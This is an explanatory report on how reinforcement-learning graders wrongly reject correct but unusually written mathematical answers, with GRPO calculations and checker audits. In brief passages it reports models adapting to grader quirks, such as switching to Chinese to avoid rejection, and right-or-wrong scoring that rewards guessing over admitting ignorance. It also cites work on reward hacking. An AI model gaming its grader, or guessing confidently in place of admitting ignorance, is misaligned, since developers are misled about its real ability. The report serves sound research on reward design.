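# When graders punish correct but unconventional reasoning during reinforcement learning

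## What does it mean for a grader to reject a correct answer?

Developers now teach language models much of their mathematics and programming by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader is usually a program and sometimes another language model. One mistake it makes is to give no reward to a correct answer because its designer did not foresee the answer's notation, argument or framing.

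*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a trigonometry problem that gives sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10 for acute angles α and β, and asks for β. The stored answer is π/4. The model answered 45°, which is the same angle in degrees instead of radians, but the checking program marked it wrong. In another case, the stored answer was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four things from n. The model wrote out the formula for it, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, and the program marked that wrong too. In training, either verdict means a reward of 0, the same as for a nonsense answer.

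### The training loop

A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses and samples one each time it answers, so asking the same question twice can produce two different solutions. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each sampled response a rollout.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that made this style of training popular, describes the loop. At each step, the developers sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with the stored one. For programming problems, the grader ran the model's code on test cases. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compared each rollout's reward with the average for the same question and changed the model's weights to make above-average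 rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the same cycle, with the customer supplying the grader. The guide covers a service that OpenAI is now winding down.

The reward is the policy's only information about whether a rollout was right, since this loop gives the policy no worked solutions. The algorithm therefore treats a correct rollout with a reward of 0 like any other failure. If other rollouts in its group earned a 1, the update makes this correct rollout less likely.

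### Kinds of grader

An answer checker is a program that extracts the final answer from a response, tidies it up and compares it with a reference answer by fixed rules. The crudest version is the string check in OpenAI's *Graders*. In its strictest mode, it returns 1 if two strings match exactly, including capital letters, and 0 otherwise. Better checkers do some algebra before comparing, but they can still reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited a widely used checking library and found that two of its configurations rejected the answer ½ when a full stop followed it.

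A test suite grades a program by running it on prepared inputs and checking the outputs. It normally doesn't evaluate how the code is written.

A proof checker does the same job for formal mathematics. The usual one is Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small core program, can verify every step of a proof. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives a positive reward only if Lean validates the entire proof. Lean also reports errors step by step, which makes finer grading possible. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) counts a step without an error as verified even if the whole proof fails.

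A judge is a language model that reads the response, often next to a reference answer, and returns a verdict or a score. Judges can accept correct answers in forms that fixed rules reject. For example, in the study by Huang and colleagues, a small language model converted 45° to radians and accepted the answer. But a judge's score also depends heavily on its instructions. One sample prompt in OpenAI's *Graders* tells the judge to give 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0.5 for something "somewhat similar in meaning", so a judge that followed it literally would give a perfect paraphrase only 0.5.

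A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a judge applies to a response. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward rises when the response meets the desirable criteria and avoids the undesirable ones. Language models often write the rubric. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), models wrote 7 to 20 items per question from a reference answer and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

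A process reward model scores the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts an outcome reward, which is a single 1 or 0 for the final answer, with a process reward, which is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one term for each of the T steps. Scoring every step gives the policy more detailed feedback, but it also gives the grader T chances to be wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that current process reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps.

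### False negatives, false positives and two percentages that people confuse

A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects. A false positive is an incorrect response that the grader accepts. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 rollouts and a grader sorts them as follows (the counts are invented):

| | Grader accepts (reward 1) | Grader rejects (reward 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 720 | 80 (false negatives) | 800 |
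| Incorrect response | 4 (false positives) | 196 | 200 |
| Total | 724 | 276 | 1,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, or P(reward 0 | response correct). Here it is 80 out of 800, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the grader accepts, here 4 out of 200, or 2%.

The share of rejected responses that are correct is a different number, 29% (80 of 276). It depends on the policy as much as on the grader. If a weaker policy got only 200 of 1,000 questions right and the grader's two error rates stayed the same, the grader would reject 20 correct responses and 784 incorrect ones. The correct share of rejections would fall to 2.5% because the policy gave more wrong answers.

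Some papers confuse a checker's false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses it rejects, with the share of rejected responses that are correct. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected about 226,000 responses that one answer checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of them were correct, but its abstract describes this figure as a share of all the model's responses. Xin later cites another paper for "reported false-negative rates near 38%", which looks like the same figure mislabeled. The actual false-negative rate was probably much lower. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, or roughly a million in all. If the checker accepted most of the rest and was usually right to, it rejected closer to 10% of the correct ones. The 14% that Huang and colleagues report for checkers of this type is a true false-negative rate, because they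 took the correct responses and counted how many the checkers rejected.

### Random and systematic errors

Two graders with the same false-negative rate can lead a policy to learn different things, because one may make random errors and the other systematic ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on some other property of the question or the response.

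The rejection of 45° is systematic, because a fixed rule that fails to match degrees with radians will fail every time. A policy can learn from this, since its rollouts in radians earn rewards and its rollouts in degrees do not. Random rejections would give it no such pattern to learn. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal sums with a grader that gave 0 to correct answers containing a common piece of mathematical typesetting code, and the models stopped using the code. Another of their graders rejected correct answers in English. The policy avoided the rejections by answering in Chinese, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

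A systematic false-negative rate can therefore fall during training as the policy drops whatever triggers the rejections, whereas a random error rate stays the same. Whether this is harmful depends on what the policy drops. Switching to radians for angles is harmless, but if the trigger were a method of proof, training would discourage the policy from using it.

Some systematic errors come from the question itself, which leaves the policy much less room to adapt. If the reference answer is wrong, for example, no rewording of the correct answer will earn the reward.

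### Three senses of "unconventional"

Most of the false negatives that researchers have measured are answers whose notation, brevity or language is unusual but whose mathematical content matches the reference answer. *TinyV* lists many of these. For example, the model writes k < −5 where the reference has (−∞, −5), uses a decimal comma where the reference has 3.14, or says "odd" where the reference has "Any odd number of participants".

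An unusual route is a separate case, in which the model reaches the result by a proof or program unlike the reference solution. An answer checker cannot penalise this directly, since it never reads the reasoning. The developers of the first *DeepSeek-R1* model left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined patterns would limit exploration. Lean does read the proof, but it checks it against the rules of logic, not against a reference solution. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by having Lean check its proofs, sometimes finds valid proofs that differ from the known human ones.

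The risk of rejecting a correct answer is greater when a judge or rubric works from one official solution. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) prints an evaluation platform's instructions for writing olympiad marking schemes, which permit an alternative path only where the official solution allows for it. Clear examples of the resulting error are hard to find, though. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a judge that gave too little credit to a valid proof by coordinates. The model had mislabelled a point, and the judge treated everything that depended on the label as unjustified, so the low score was at least partly due to a writing error rather than the unconventional method.

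Finally, the model may give an unusual kind of response by declining to answer, perhaps because the question has no answer, because the model does not know it, or because it ought to refuse the request. A grader that compares answers with a reference has no category for this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the usual right-or-wrong scoring gives "I don't know" the same zero as a confident mistake, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes the same assumption in its formal analysis. Under such a rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

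### Correct by whose standard?

Every definition above depends on the word "correct", which for a grader means meeting the standard its designer had in mind. Gupta and Joshi define errors against the reward that the designer intends and say that this is "already a choice". A right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but a success if only the final answer matters.

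A rough test is to imagine showing the rejected response to the designer. With 45° the designer would surely admit the mistake. In other cases the designer might well defend the zero, and then the disagreement is about the goal, which a more accurate grader would not settle. For example, the *TinyV* catalogue lists 85.71 against a reference answer of 600/7, and 1.3% against 1.27%, as correct answers that a checker may wrongly reject, but a teacher who had asked for the exact value would reject them too.

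The wording of a question can also leave doubt about whether an answer is correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives its judge the example of a question about whether a fraction equivalent to 7/13 exists whose denominator exceeds its numerator by 24. The reference answer is 28/52, and the instructions tell the judge to accept a bare "Yes". That answers the literal question correctly, but whoever wrote the problem presumably wanted the fraction.

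For proofs, the designer also has to decide how much rigour to demand. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instructs its judge not to fail a solution for style, brevity or incomplete rigour unless it can name a specific error, and to pass the solution when in doubt. A solution with a gap in the argument could pass there and lose marks at an olympiad without either grader being wrong. Even Lean doesn't remove the problem, because its kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, which, as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) warns, may differ from the claim the author meant to prove.

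Xin deals with this by specifying what each answer checker is supposed to handle. Rejecting a correct answer because of a trailing full stop counts as a defect, but rejecting one because it is in a box does not if the checker was never supposed to handle boxed answers. Xin calls these assignments a judgement call and publishes them so that others can object.

Sometimes the preference about form is deliberate. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward for the proportion of the reasoning in the target language, added because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese. The reward slightly lowered performance in tests, but the developers kept it because it made the reasoning more readable. In a worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the answer "Yes, Copernicus follows GDPR standards" (Copernicus is a fictional company, GDPR the European data-protection law) scores 0.75, while a version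 that also mentions the compliance documents scores 1. The shorter answer is true, but it scores lower because the designer wanted more detail.

Abstention is the hardest case to classify, because the designer has to decide how much reward it should earn. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the reward for "I don't know" as a number to tune, and finds that moderate values can cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The model's purpose determines how many right answers a developer should give up to avoid one wrong answer.

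## How does a wrongly withheld reward change the model?

GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same question, so the effect of a false negative depends on the other rollouts in the group.

### One group of eight

If a question's G rollouts earn rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. For each rollout, the algorithm computes the weight change that would make the rollout more likely, multiplies it by the advantage, and averages the results. The update therefore raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

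Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct and conventional, two are correct but written in a way the grader rejects, and three are wrong. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484.

| Rollouts | Advantage with a faultless grader | Advantage with this grader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 conventional and correct | +0.77 | +1.29 |
| 2 unusual and correct | +0.77 | −0.77 |
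| 3 wrong | −1.29 | −0.77 |

The update penalizes the correct but unusual solutions exactly as much as the wrong ones. Because fewer solutions now earn a reward, it also reinforces the conventional solutions too strongly and penalizes the wrong ones too little.

The push is even stronger on questions that the policy has mastered. If all eight rollouts are correct, a faultless grader gives each a reward of 1, and the policy learns nothing from them. If the grader wrongly rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

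### Groups in which every reward is 0

On a harder question, the policy may be able to reach the correct answer only through unusual reasoning. Suppose two rollouts are correct but unusual and the other six are wrong. All eight rewards are 0, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the two correct solutions. With an accurate grader, those two rollouts would each have had an advantage of +1.73.

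Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with eight rollouts per question, and had language models re-label the answers. Early in training, the answer checker marked all eight rollouts wrong on 50% of the questions, while the language models did so on 35%. So on about 15% of the questions, the policy had found a correct answer and got no reward for it. The difference shrank later in training.

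Groups also often have uniform rewards because many questions are too easy or too hard for a given model. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight rollouts from a smaller Qwen model, and 65–67% had uniform rewards, depending on the checker. This total does not separate out the groups that were uniform because of false negatives. Some training algorithms discard all groups with uniform rewards, as Gupta and Joshi note, along with any correct rollouts the checker failed to recognise.

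A wrongly withheld reward probably matters most on hard questions, since a policy that solves a question only once or twice in eight attempts has few other chances of a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader working without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

### How errors shrink the learning signal

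For random errors, a short calculation gives the average effect. Write FNR for the false-negative rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. A correct rollout earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FNR − FPR

Subtracting the group's mean lowers the average rewards of correct and wrong rollouts by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at J, which statisticians call Youden's index. With a faultless grader the difference would be 1, so random errors multiply the signal that separates correct from wrong rollouts by J. The grader in the earlier table of invented counts has a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so its J is 0.88.

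This scaling is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor, because errors also change the spread of the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the factor J for both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division.

The first group of eight shows the scaling at work. The grader rejected two of the five correct rollouts and accepted none of the wrong ones, so J was 0.6. With a faultless grader, the average advantage of the correct rollouts would have been 2.07 above that of the wrong ones. With the faulty grader it was 1.24 above, which is 60% as much. (The standard deviation happens to be the same in both cases.)

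### Does a weaker signal change where training ends?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether grading errors only slow learning down or also change its outcome. They sorted the possible responses to a question into a few modes, some correct and some wrong. They then replaced the random update from each group with its average, a simplification known as a mean-field approximation. If p is the policy's probability of giving a wrong response, then with one correct and one wrong mode

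dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time, η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Since η, σ(p) and p²(1 − p)² are all positive, the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards 0.
- If J is 0, correct and wrong responses earn the same average reward, and the policy drifts without improving.
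- If J is below 0, the grader rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones, and the policy unlearns what it knew.

The exception is a policy that never produces a correct response to begin with. It does not improve whatever the value of J, because the update has no correct responses to reinforce.

If a grader's only errors are false negatives, J = 1 − FNR, which is positive unless the grader rejects every correct response. In this theory, false negatives alone can therefore never reverse learning. Rad and colleagues say that when J is positive, grader errors affect "rate, not fate". In their coding experiments, learning went in the predicted directions, but the runs with noisier graders had reached lower accuracy when training stopped.

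The slowdown can be large, however. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. But if a grader rejects half of all correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, their equation implies that training takes 2.4 times as many steps to get from 50% wrong responses to 10%, and 5.5 times as many to get to 1% (this report's calculation).

False negatives slow learning late in training because rewards are divided by their standard deviation. With a faultless grader, the rewards become nearly uniform as the policy improves, so their standard deviation shrinks and dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep the rewards varied, which prevents this amplification. Late in training, the share of wrong responses falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives, but only 1/t with them.

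The prediction of an unchanged outcome also assumes that training doesn't penalize the policy for changing. Many developers add a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's score as it moves away from a reference policy, usually the model before training. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a penalty of fixed strength, random errors lead to strictly lower final accuracy, because they weaken the reward signal while the penalty stays the same. The loss may be tiny. At the strength of 0.001 that Xu and colleagues used, the formula still predicts almost perfect accuracy when the grader rejects 14% of correct responses.

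### A theorem about slower learning

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives slow learning. They compare a policy trained on true rewards with one trained on rewards that contain false negatives. They measure how far each policy's probabilities move in one training step using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The theorem states that the policy trained on true rewards moves further at every step.

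The analysis takes it as given that the policy trained with true rewards always has a higher success rate than the policy trained with a faulty grader, counting only the latter's successes that its grader recognises. It also assumes that the true-reward policy's success rate rises at every step and never doubles from one step to the next. Of these two further assumptions, the theorem's statement mentions only that the rate rises, but the proof uses both.

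The proof also requires the difference between the two policies' success rates to stay constant from step to step, a condition the paper does not state. Under that condition, both success rates rise by equal amounts, so most people would not say that one policy learns more slowly. A policy can also change a lot without improving. The argument from J therefore better supports the claim that false negatives slow learning.

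### A correct style with its own rejection rate

The theory so far assumes that the grader is equally likely to reject any correct response. Rad and colleagues build this into their derivation by giving all correct modes the same expected advantage. Real checkers reject some correct responses more often than others. Xin compared checkers with human labels and found that one numerical checker was right about every answer with a written unit, but only 75% of answers that ended in a full stop.

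An overall J can hide such differences. Suppose that 5% of a policy's correct responses are in an unusual style, and the grader rejects 40% of those but makes no other errors. The overall false-negative rate is 2% and J is 0.98, which looks nearly perfect. If training then eliminates the unusual style, J rises to 1, but only because the policy no longer produces the responses that the grader misjudged.

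The effect on the style itself is easy to work out (the calculations from here to the end of the discussion of rare styles are original, except where a source is named). Let the grader always accept the conventional style, reject the unusual one with probability f, and never accept a wrong answer. Let m be the group's mean reward. Before any division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage of the unusual style is

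(1 − f) − m

The conventional style gets 1 − m and a wrong answer gets −m. For f = 0.4:

| Mean reward m | Conventional style | Unusual style | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Early in training, when most responses are wrong, a style that earns a reward 60% of the time is better than average, so the update reinforces it. Once the mean reward passes 0.6, the same style is worse than average and the update suppresses it, even though the grader hasn't changed. At every stage, the unusual style's advantage is lower than the conventional style's by f, so its probability falls relative to the conventional style's even while the update is reinforcing it.

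Training suppresses the unusual style only when another style earns more reward. If the unusual style were the only correct one, a policy that always used it would average 0.6, so the mean reward could never exceed 0.6 and the style's advantage would never turn negative. False negatives of this kind therefore threaten variety more than accuracy, at least where a conventional solution exists.

### What a KL penalty preserves

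A KL penalty might be expected to protect the unusual style, since it pulls the policy back towards a model that used it. With a penalty of strength b, training maximises

average reward − b · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the KL term is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of (policy probability / reference probability). It is 0 when the two policies are identical. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard solution, in which the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / b) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

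The conventional style has an average reward of 1 and the unusual style 1 − f. At the optimum, the odds of the unusual style against the conventional one are therefore the original odds multiplied by exp(−f/b), which is about 0.05 for f = 0.3 and b = 0.1. An unusual style that started out as common as the conventional one would end up with about 5% of the correct responses, and one that started with 20% would end up with little more than 1%.

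Weaker penalties protect the style less. At b = 0.001, the strength at which the predicted loss of accuracy was negligible, the factor is exp(−300), which is effectively zero. GRPO would suppress the style even more strongly, because it divides by the standard deviation, which at least doubles the difference in reward.

Some penalties average over the reference policy's responses instead, and these shrink the unusual style less. In the example with equal starting shares, the unusual style would make up about 14% of the correct responses. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best-rewarded strategy still takes nearly all the probability once the penalty is small enough compared with the differences in reward.

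This analysis assumes that rejection is random. If the errors are systematic, a style with f = 0.3 may consist of 70% responses that always pass and 30% that always fail, perhaps because of a full stop. If the policy can tell the two apart, it drops the failing ones and keeps the rest. The style's odds then fall only to about 0.7 of their original value, compared with 0.05 under random rejection. So a solution method could survive a checker that rejects its usual notation, as long as the policy learns to write the result differently.

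### Rare styles

A policy gets direct feedback on a reasoning style only when a rollout uses it. If each rollout has a 2% chance of using the style, it appears in about 15% of groups of eight (1 − 0.98⁸). The other 85% provide no direct feedback on the style but still reinforce other styles. If the grader rejects the style 40% of the time, only about 9% of all groups contain an accepted example.

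Larger groups help. With 16 rollouts per question, as in the training of *DeepSeek-R1*, the style would appear in about 28% of groups. But Rad and colleagues find that the random fluctuations caused by finite groups shrink only with the square root of the group size. They compare this randomness to genetic drift, in which a rare gene can disappear from a small population even if it isn't harmful. A rare style could therefore die out by chance, and occasional false negatives would make that more likely.

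### What is different in real training

These calculations assume that training can adjust the probability of each style on each question separately. In a real model, all questions and styles share the same weights, so an update that suppresses a style on one question can also suppress it on others where the grader would have accepted it. Rewards on other questions can likewise preserve the style. If a checker rejects a style on 30% of questions and the model cannot distinguish those questions from the rest, the effect is the same as if rejection were random, and the harsher factor of 0.05 applies.

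A single solution can mix styles, for example by using an unusual method with conventional notation or by switching methods halfway through. GRPO gives one advantage to the whole rollout, so a rejection caused by the final line also counts against the reasoning that led there. Accepted conventional rollouts that share some of those steps would partly offset this, so the net effect on a method is hard to predict from how often its answers are rejected.

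Developers also usually clip updates, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. This keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much. Rad and colleagues show that clipping does not affect their average dynamics when the steps are small. Their result does not cover large steps, where clipping could slow both the suppression of a style and its recovery.

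Random errors may not average out within a group as well as the theory assumes. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on rollouts for the same question. At that level, eight rollouts give about as much information about the errors as 1.7 independent ones would. Part of the correlation may come from differences in question difficulty, which Xin did not separate from differences in answer form. Still, if all the correct rollouts in a group use the same rejected notation, sampling more of them won't help.

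A language model may also be unable to reach the optimum with a KL penalty. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and may be unable to represent the ideal spread of probability over all correct responses, but it can easily learn to repeat one of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore argues, as a qualitative prediction, that a weak penalty drives a real model towards a few correct outputs even when the grader makes no mistakes.

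Finally, rejection rates can fall as the policy stops producing whatever triggers rejection, as happened in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues. Rad and colleagues allow for changing rates in their equations but kept them fixed in their experiments. There is not yet an equivalent of the mean-field theory for errors that depend on the response, which Gupta and Joshi call the largest gap in the field.

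## How often do checkers of mathematical answers reject correct ones?

Common answer checkers reject between 5% and 22% of correct answers on competition mathematics, and the same checkers reject around half on general science questions. The rates vary so much because a checker works through several steps, and each step handles some ways of writing an answer but fails on others.

### Extract, normalise, compare

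The checker first has to find the answer in the response. In Xin's study of rollout groups, the program took the contents of the last box or, if there was no box, the text after "answer is". If that phrase was missing too, it took the last non-empty line. A checker without such fallbacks may treat the surrounding words as part of the answer and reject "The answer is ½" when the reference is ½. Xin's audit of checkers tried this prefix on three of them, and they accepted only 28% to 49% of the correct answers with the prefix. Xin doesn't count these rejections as defects, but the policy still loses the reward if a developer forgets to extract the answer first.

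The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that have no mathematical meaning. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language whose frac and dfrac commands print the same fraction at different sizes. One checker in the audit rejected ½ written with dfrac when the reference used frac. Units also often cause mismatches. Xu and colleagues list a response of 18.8 against a reference of 18.8°.

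The last step is to compare the two answers. Some checkers compare only text, while others calculate numerical values or do algebra. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 12/36, which a checker may mark wrong when the reference answer is 1/3. Simple arithmetic would prevent that error. Recognizing that 1/∛4 equals 2^(−2/3), another pair on the list by Xu and colleagues, takes more algebra, and a text comparison would miss the match.

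A checker may also fail to return a verdict. One checker in Xin's audit compared answers as text, then as numbers, then algebraically. It couldn't process 12.7% of the correct answers, but it accepted all the others. Unless the developer handles such failures separately, the unprocessed answers presumably receive a reward of 0 as well.

### 226,000 rejected responses

The 226,000 rejected responses that Xu and colleagues collected were to problems from Big-Math-RL-Verified, a set of more than 250,000 problems with reference answers. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek wrote the responses, and a widely used program called Prime Verifier checked them. The audit covers only responses with a boxed answer, so it leaves out correct answers that got no reward because they weren't boxed.

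Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Grok-3-mini, then re-judged each rejected response against the reference answer. A response counted as a false negative only if both models called it correct. About 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were false negatives by this test. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with the models on one.

That manual check shows that nearly all the counted false negatives were real. Nobody reviewed the responses that remained classified as wrong, so the number the two models missed is unknown. Since both models had to agree before a response counted as a false negative, 38.5% is more likely too low than too high.

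This is a share of the rejections, not a false-negative rate, which was probably nearer 10%. In the same audit, Prime Verifier rejected at least one correct response on 42.1% of the 95,000 questions that had any rejected response, or on about 16% of all questions in the set.

The share was higher during training. In the run described earlier, on 5,000 hard questions, an average of about 20% of rollouts were correct answers that the checker rejected. By the end, 46.7% of the questions had produced at least one false negative. For a related Qwen model specialised in mathematics, the figure was 50.5%. These questions may not be typical, because the researchers chose them partly for their low pass rates. If the same checker was used to calculate those rates, questions whose correct answers it kept rejecting would have looked hard.

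### What the rejected answers looked like

Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subclasses and had Grok-3-mini assign the labels. The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, for example when the model writes "1 and 3" and the reference has "1,3". Formatting came second and notation third. The remaining classes cover equivalent expressions, numerical forms, the layout of sets and lists, and the choice of symbols.

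Some false rejections would be easy to fix with a new rule. A checker could ignore the order of a set of solutions or accept (1;2;3) for (1,2,3). In other cases, whether the answers match depends on the question. If the reference ends in πk and the response in nπ, the two agree only if k and n both stand for an arbitrary integer, which a checker can't determine from the two answers alone. Comparing "w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1" with "16,3,1,1" also requires the question, because the order of the bare numbers matters.

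The share of rejected responses that were correct also depended heavily on the source of the questions. For CN_K12, a set of Chinese school problems, it was more than half.

### False-negative rates for three common checkers

Huang and colleagues measured the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets, collected responses from several models, and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked a sample of these decisions and agreed with nearly all of them. The table gives each checker's false-negative rate on responses by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The last row comes from a later test on a broader set of questions, including physics and finance.

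| Question set | VERL checker | Qwen-Math checker | Hugging Face checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 65% | 42% | 53% |

The 14% average false-negative rate that Huang and colleagues report matches only the VERL checker, which mostly compares text and can't interpret LaTeX. The other two checkers can interpret LaTeX, and their rates average 7% to 8% on the four mathematical sets. Switching from the VERL checker to either of them would remove almost half of the false negatives with little downside.

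Checkers reject correct answers more often when the questions are harder and more varied. Skywork-OR1 is newer and harder than MATH, which has tidy answers. These sets still favour the checkers, because the people who compiled most of them kept questions with short answers that a program could check. Answers to the science questions were less uniform, and no checker recognised more than 58% of the correct ones.

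The Hugging Face checker also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, about 8% for the two DeepSeek reasoning models and noticeably less for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that only the stronger models solve the complicated questions, which have complicated answers. If that is right, a checker's false-negative rate will tend to rise as the model improves during training, at least until it learns which forms of answer the checker accepts.

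### Rewriting the reference answers

In an audit published in September 2026, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop or multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong, so the audit needs no judges or human labels. The rewrites and some other tests, including deliberately wrong answers, produced 307,420 verdicts from four checkers.

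The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that they were supposed to handle. Those rewrites differed between checkers, although Xin describes the spread as "on identical inputs". The top scorer, a program that tidies up text, rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but this didn't count against it because it wasn't supposed to handle those forms. Its lead also depends on the 2,000 reference answers that Xin created to cover rare forms. For answers from real datasets, it accepted 87.8% of the rewrites, while the checker that sometimes fails to return a verdict accepted 88.3%.

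Two of the four checkers were settings of the same library, Math-Verify (the Hugging Face checker in the table above). One setting looks for LaTeX and the other for plain expressions, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Some disagreement is expected because the comparison includes rewrites that the plain setting was not designed to read. But papers seldom report which setting they used, and a developer who picks the wrong one may reject a large share of correct answers without noticing.

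Changes to spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain one. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematics. That is true of the audit, but half of the rewrites scored in the LaTeX setting were changes of this kind. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of them and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so it was just as unreliable on sets. Sets caused few failures because few were tested. They are also rare in the real datasets, where set and interval notation made up only 0.1% of the reference answers.

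These percentages show which forms a checker can't read but, as Xin acknowledges, they don't measure how often a policy will use those forms. The results therefore aren't necessarily a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real responses, although Xin calls them one. Math-Verify's LaTeX setting rejected 20% of the rewrites, whereas Huang and colleagues found that the same library rejected about 7% of correct real responses to mathematical questions.

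### Eight rollouts to the same question

Xin's second study, also from September 2026, applied four sets of grading rules to real rollouts from a small Qwen model. Exact text matching accepted 24.7% of all responses and the most lenient rules accepted 26.3%, so exact matching missed about 6% of the answers that the most lenient rules accepted. Switching between any two sets of rules changed the sign of at least one rollout's advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. With simple boxed answers from a weak model, even a crude checker does little damage by rejecting correct answers.

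False negatives matter more when they hit every correct rollout in a group. The correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier suggests that this could be common, and it varies widely with the form of the answer:

| Form of the answer | Correlation within a group |
|---|---|
| Units | 0.00 |
| Stray spaces at the end | 0.09 |
| Fractions | 0.47 |
| Other symbolic expressions | 0.59 |
| Intervals and tuples | 0.66 |
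| Square roots | 0.69 |

This makes intuitive sense because only one of eight rollouts for a question may end with a stray space, whereas all eight will contain a square root if the answer does. The spaces and punctuation that dominated the first audit would be a fairly mild problem in training, since the checker would usually accept other rollouts for the same question. Rejected intervals and roots would be worse, even though they are rarer.

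These correlations have a serious weakness, however, because Xin calculated them from the checkers' verdicts and not from human labels. A group in which the model got the question wrong eight times therefore looks much like a group in which the checker made the same mistake eight times. Questions whose answers contain roots or intervals may simply be harder. The study collected human labels for 5,556 responses, but used them to compare checkers and not to recalculate the correlations.

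### When the reference answer is wrong

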